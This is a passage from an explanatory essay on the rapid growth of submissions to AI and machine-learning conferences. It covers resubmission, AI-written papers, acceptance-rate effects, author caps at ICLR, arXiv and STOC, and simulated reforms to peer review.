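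The effect of career rewards is harder to measure. Many people need a certain number of papers at good venues to start or finish a doctorate, get a job or win promotion. Reiter (2026), in *what is the purpose of acl conferences*, suspects that this explains much of the rise in submissions to the main language-processing conferences. People had these reasons to publish long before 2024, so career rewards alone can't explain why growth sped up, but they help explain why people wrote so many more papers once papers took less effort to write.

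Rejected papers add to the total because their authors resubmit them. This is often sensible even if the paper hasn't changed, since acceptance depends partly on luck. Suppose each paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at each conference and its authors give up after three attempts. Then 1,000 new papers produce about 2,300 submissions, an average of 2.3 each (1 + 0.75 + 0.75²). Resubmission therefore multiplies any growth in the number of new papers, but it causes growth itself only if authors become more persistent or acceptance rates fall.

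Nobody seems to have published the share of submissions to a leading AI conference that are resubmissions, but it could be large. If NeurIPS kept its 2025 acceptance rate in 2026, it rejected about 23,000 papers, nearly as many as ICML received that year. Other conferences would therefore get many extra papers even if only some of those were resubmitted.

AI-written papers get the most attention. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports early estimates by Pangram, which makes software for detecting machine-written text. Pangram estimated that AI had written more than half of the text in 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions, and that people had written most or all of it in 61%. That 9% is about 1,800 papers, and ICLR received about 8,100 more papers than the year before. If the detector is accurate, papers written mostly by AI accounted for less than a quarter of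 the increase.

However, the share of machine-written text is a poor measure of what AI contributed, because a researcher can have AI run the experiments and then write the paper by hand. Briefly cites a study in *Science* which found that adopting language models raised researchers' output by as much as 89.3%. Pangram's estimate is also from 2025, and AI could do far more of the work a year later. The number of trained researchers can't have tripled between ICLR 2026 and ICLR 2027, so AI is the most likely reason for most of that jump.

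Public research budgets don't explain the recent growth either. Schöning notes in *What Happens When CHI Reaches 30,000 Submissions in 2030?* that government spending on research in OECD countries grew by only 0.6% in 2023 and 0.5% in 2024. These figures exclude companies, which have invested heavily in AI.

Some submissions are unfinished. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 papers at ICLR 2027 with hypothetical results or blanks where results should be. In one, five tables have notes saying that the values are simulated and should be replaced with real ones. Shah found the papers with an automated search and checked them by hand. Twenty papers out of more than 50,000 don't show how common the problem is, and Shah doesn't claim that AI wrote them or that anyone meant to deceive.

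Shah, who is also an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were heading for desk rejection. Most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own papers, according to TMLR. These ten submissions had already looked weak, so we can't infer much about typical authors from them.

AI also makes it easier to send a conference several versions of one paper, which ICLR (2025) has threatened to punish severely. Correct but pointless papers are a burden too, because they take as long to review as important ones and checking for errors won't filter them out. ICLR's chairs argue that current AI systems have poor taste in research questions, and they cite a post about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability" by the chairs of COLM, a conference on language models.

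### What extra papers do to an acceptance rate

Additional weak submissions lower a conference's acceptance rate if it accepts the same number of papers as before. If it keeps the rate steady, it lowers its standard but looks just as selective. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 serious papers and accepts 250. The next year it receives 1,000 equally good papers and 200 that have no chance. To keep its rate at 25%, it has to accept 300.

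Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* that someone could exploit a fixed acceptance rate on purpose. A group would submit many AI-written papers that it expected the conference to reject, so that the conference accepted more of the others, including the group's real papers. If a conference accepts a share α of all submissions and receives *H* serious papers and *A* hopeless ones, a serious paper's chance of acceptance is:

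α × (1 + *A*/*H*)

In the example, this is 25% × 1.2, or 30%.

The threat depends on conferences keeping their acceptance rates steady, and many do. Shan and colleagues calculate that NeurIPS accepted an average of 25.5% of papers from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. They consider this steady rate an implicit policy. But ICLR let its rate fall when submissions jumped, from 31.7% in 2025 to 27.0% in 2026, according to Paper Copilot. At the 2025 rate, it would have accepted about 950 more papers in 2026.

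Deliberate denominator gaming, which means submitting fake papers so that a fixed acceptance rate lets in more serious ones, also looks like a poor strategy. Raising every serious paper's chance from 25% to 27.5% would take one fake paper for every ten serious ones, or about 3,000 at a conference the size of NeurIPS, and nearly all of the benefit would go to other people. No such attack seems to have come to light. Ordinary weak papers matter more because they have the same effect without anyone planning it, so readers can't tell from a steady acceptance rate whether a conference has kept its standard.

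### Caps and the limit on new authors

Conferences need limits because they can't find enough reviewers. In 2026, ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. If ICLR 2027 received 56,000 papers and each paper got as many reviews as in 2026, the same reviewers would have to write about twelve each. Recruiting is hard even for smaller tasks. NeurIPS invited 1,021 people, mostly former top reviewers, to assess its 2026 workshop proposals, and 353 agreed.

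ICLR's author guidelines set two limits for 2027. Nobody may be an author of more than 20 submissions, or of more than one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, a person needs at least one accepted paper at a venue on ICLR's list, which includes the main conferences on machine learning, general AI, vision, language processing and robotics, and several journals. A past acceptance at one of these venues therefore lets a person submit more papers. A theorist who has published only at COLT or at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, doesn't qualify, although the chairs invite suggestions for the list and can grant some exceptions.

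ICLR limits how many papers each author can submit. After authors register their abstracts, it warns those who are over the limit. If they are still over it at the deadline, ICLR rejects their excess papers at random. This can hurt coauthors who did nothing wrong. If a professor is on 23 submissions, three over the limit, one of the three rejected papers may be a student's only submission.

The chairs defend the limit on new authors with data from 2026. About 20% of that year's submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and about 40% of those shared an author with another paper in that group. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the papers with no author on the committee and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers, though some were excellent. (A quarter of 20% of the valid submissions is nearly 1,000 papers, but ICLR reported 779 desk rejections in total, so the two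 figures probably use different counts.) The chairs say they want every paper to get a fair review and aren't judging people by their academic qualifications.

The same figures show why the limit can't reduce the workload much. If 40% of the papers without a reviewer came from people who had submitted several, those papers made up about 8% of all submissions. The limit would have blocked fewer than that, since each author could still have submitted one.

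The 20-paper cap affects even fewer people, because fewer than 0.2% of ICLR 2026 authors were on more than 20 papers. The chairs doubt that anyone can contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the cap that high because students in large groups can't always control which papers their professor joins, and a stricter cap at short notice could have harmed those students. The cap also stops people from getting round the other limit on a large scale, since an experienced researcher can lend their name to at most 20 papers.

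The chairs admit that this loophole gives new authors a reason to offer co-authorship to someone who did none of the work, and they have asked people to report such offers. They also admit that the rules restrict established researchers from other fields and young researchers with several good papers that earlier conferences rejected after poor reviews. The chairs believe that leaving things as they were would have been worse for most authors.

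Other venues have also set limits. CVPR 2027 allows up to 25 submissions per author, and TMLR announced annual quotas in June 2026. For 2026, NeurIPS limited each person to organising two workshop proposals and each proposal to eight organisers.

arXiv's cap is much tighter. Since 1 October 2026 it has allowed each submitter two papers per calendar month, as Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, reports. Moderators were struggling to keep up, according to Gault (2026), and 闻乐 adds that arXiv complained of "thin" papers and of authors who slice one study into several. A paper that arXiv turns away still uses up part of the quota, because a moderator has already spent time on it. The rule applies to every subject, so a mathematician with three finished papers also has to wait.

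arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the number per day hardly changed. One month is too short to judge the rule. Co-authors can presumably also take turns submitting, so a team of five could post ten papers a month.

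### Making authors stand behind their work

Some rules are meant to make careless submissions embarrassing or troublesome. ICLR's chairs think their long-standing policy of publishing authors' names on rejected papers has become more useful now that AI can write papers, because people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to have their name on the result. The policy evidently doesn't deter everyone, since it was in force throughout ICLR's growth.

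STOC went further with an experiment for its 2027 meeting. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says it is concerned that people can now use AI to write papers on important problems that they don't understand themselves. Nobody may submit more than five papers. STOC publishes every submission at the start, with its authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

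Making a video takes little time for an author who understands the paper and more for one who doesn't. The video also gives reviewers a quick introduction to a difficult proof. But an author can rehearse a script that AI wrote, and nobody asks questions, so a video tests understanding less well than the talks at a board that some theorists now recommend for hiring. STOC also gives up anonymity. In the experiment at the WSDM conference, reviewers who saw authors' names favoured well-known people and institutions, so STOC's rule may cause some papers by unknown authors to be rejected.

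Submissions grew despite these requirements. STOC's public list had 1,665 papers in November 2026, about twice as many as at each of its two previous meetings. There might have been more without the rules, and some of the new papers may be very good, given how many open problems AI helped solve that year.

### What limits achieve in a simulation

Arbuzov and colleagues, three independent researchers, simulated the effects of limits on submissions. Their model gives each paper a quality, drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1. A reviewer sees this quality plus random noise with variance *v*. If a committee averages three reviews, the noise in its average is *v*/3, and the averages of two committees have a correlation of:

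1 / (1 + *v*/3)

Setting *v* to 2.45 gives a correlation of 0.55, which is what NeurIPS measured in 2014. In the model, a second committee then accepts 50.5% of the papers that the first accepted. This is close to the share in both NeurIPS experiments, even though the researchers didn't fit the model to that share.

NeurIPS 2026 needed about 184,000 hours of reviewing, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. To test limits on submissions, Arbuzov and colleagues added authors of varying ability to their simulation and ran the simulated conference three times, so that some authors had already had a paper accepted. They tested ICLR's rule for new authors and two stricter limits of their own. One allows a submission only if at least one author has had a paper accepted before. The other lets each lead author submit only the two papers they rate highest.

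| Limit | Papers submitted | Reviewing hours saved | Share of the best 3% of papers accepted | Share of blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | | 91% | |
| ICLR's rule for new authors | 96.4% | 4% | 89% | 76% |
| Past acceptance required | 90.2% | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 75.6% | 24% | 89% | 29% |

In the model, the two rules based on past acceptances affect the newest authors, who make up 29% of all authors, far more than others. These rules don't improve quality, because authors with a past acceptance are only a tenth of a standard deviation better than the rest. The two-paper limit removes papers that are weaker on average, but it also keeps out about 6% of the best ones before anyone has read them.

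The finding on workload is convincing because it matches ICLR's own figures. The finding on quality is weaker because the model assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else and leaves out low-effort papers, which ICLR hopes to discourage. Papers without a qualified reviewer did much worse at ICLR 2026, where reviewers could not see authors' names. ICLR's rule therefore probably blocks weaker papers than the simulation suggests, but it blocks them before anyone reads them, and some would have been good.

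### Rejecting papers early

ICLR 2027 also rejected papers early to reduce the number under review. Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) reports that researchers called the process unfair and compared it to a guillotine. ICLR replied that it had to cull some papers after an "influx of poorly written AI-generated" work.

Early rejection need not be more arbitrary than a normal decision. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, committees agreed about as well on which papers belonged in the bottom two-thirds as on which to accept. But those judgments followed full reviews by several people. In Arbuzov and colleagues' model, a single review correlates with a paper's quality at 0.54, and an average of three correlates at 0.74. A conference that rejects papers after a single reading will therefore make many more mistakes, though it can limit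 the harm by rejecting only the very weakest papers.

Arbuzov and colleagues propose a version of early rejection that uses many quick judgments of each paper. For every 1,000 submissions, it works like this:

1. An AI system checks whether each paper is clear and free of basic errors, and turns back 200. It doesn't judge the idea.
2. AI drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, covering the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence. The authors correct it.
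3. Every submission names one author who must help with the reading. Each of these readers gets sets of ten summaries and puts each set in order from best to worst, which takes about an hour per set. Twenty readers rank each paper.
4. The best 300 papers get three full reviews, which check whether the paper delivers what the summary promises. The conference accepts 245.

The ranking takes 1,600 hours and the full reviews take 1,800, an average of 3.4 hours per submission instead of 6. Correcting the summaries would take authors about another half hour. Because each paper comes with its own reader, the number of readers grows with the number of papers, and new authors can submit as much as anyone else.

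In the simulation, a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% has a 95.5% chance of acceptance, compared with 74% today. A second run accepts 73% of the same papers, compared with about half today. Papers in the top 0.5% become spotlights or orals 97% of the time, compared with 37% today. Conferences could get about half of this improvement in spotlights and orals right away by choosing them by reviewers' average scores alone. However, this estimate assumes that chairs' choices only add noise, when chairs also look for work of broad interest.

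Nobody has measured how well people can judge a paper from a summary. The researchers assumed that ranking a summary in six minutes is as reliable as a full review, which seems optimistic. But even if the rankings are three times as noisy as full reviews, the same papers still have an 85.8% chance of acceptance in their model. A bigger worry, which the model can't show, is that summaries may favour work that is easy to explain over work that is strange or technical. Readers could also rank competitors' papers low to help their own, and authors may object to a machine rejecting a fifth of all submissions.

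Ranking by fellow applicants has been tried at the ALMA observatory in Chile, where astronomers who apply for telescope time rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. Across more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings showed much the same broad trends as those of the expert panels they replaced. This result may not carry over to ranking research papers by their summaries, because the proposals are short, while a summary leaves out most of a paper.

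The 700 papers cut before the final stage would also get no written reviews. Their authors would see the machine's report and roughly where their paper ranked, but not what an expert thought of it. Before adopting the system, a conference could run it alongside normal review on a tenth of its papers, as NeurIPS did with its second committees. Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest taking a random 5% of the papers that the AI check turns back and ranking them anyway, to see how many good ones the check misses. ICLR could use the same method to test its own early rejections.

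### Separating publication from the meeting

Other proposals would change what conferences are for. Hiemstra suggests that organisers invite all the speakers and leave the papers online. This would end mass reviewing, and Hiemstra hopes it would bring in more women and more researchers from low-income countries. But the result would depend on whom the organisers know and choose to invite, and an unknown student would lose one of the few ways to get their attention.

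Reiter prefers conferences to accept abstracts after a light review and leave full papers to journals, as most other sciences do. Fortnow argued for something similar in 2009. A light review would also take less of reviewers' time, which Reiter says they have little reason to volunteer for papers whose main purpose is to improve someone else's CV.

TMLR already offers a way to separate peer review from conference presentation. Since October 2025, selected TMLR papers can be presented at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR without being reviewed again. The scale is still small, and only 64 TMLR papers were chosen for NeurIPS 2026.

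Moving papers to journals doesn't reduce the number of papers, and TMLR needed quotas of its own, but it can reduce repeated reading. At three reviews per conference, a paper that two conferences reject and a third accepts takes nine reviews, or 18 hours at two hours each. A journal can send a revised paper back to the same reviewers, who already know it.

Splitting a conference between cities lets more people attend and makes room for more accepted papers, but it doesn't add reviewers. Chen, Duan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI researchers share one global system of peer review but present their papers at regional meetings. The CSPaper post's two reasons for such a change are that NeurIPS 2024 filled its 18,000-person venue and that first authors' flights to it emitted over 8,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. NeurIPS has moved partly in this direction, with 48 of its 2026 workshops in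 Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta.

The more papers conferences accept, the less an acceptance is worth to an employer. If conferences accepted every sound paper, people would have less reason to mass-produce papers. But a hiring committee with hundreds of applications would probably look for another quick sign of quality, such as an oral or a spotlight, though the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 agreed on only three of those.
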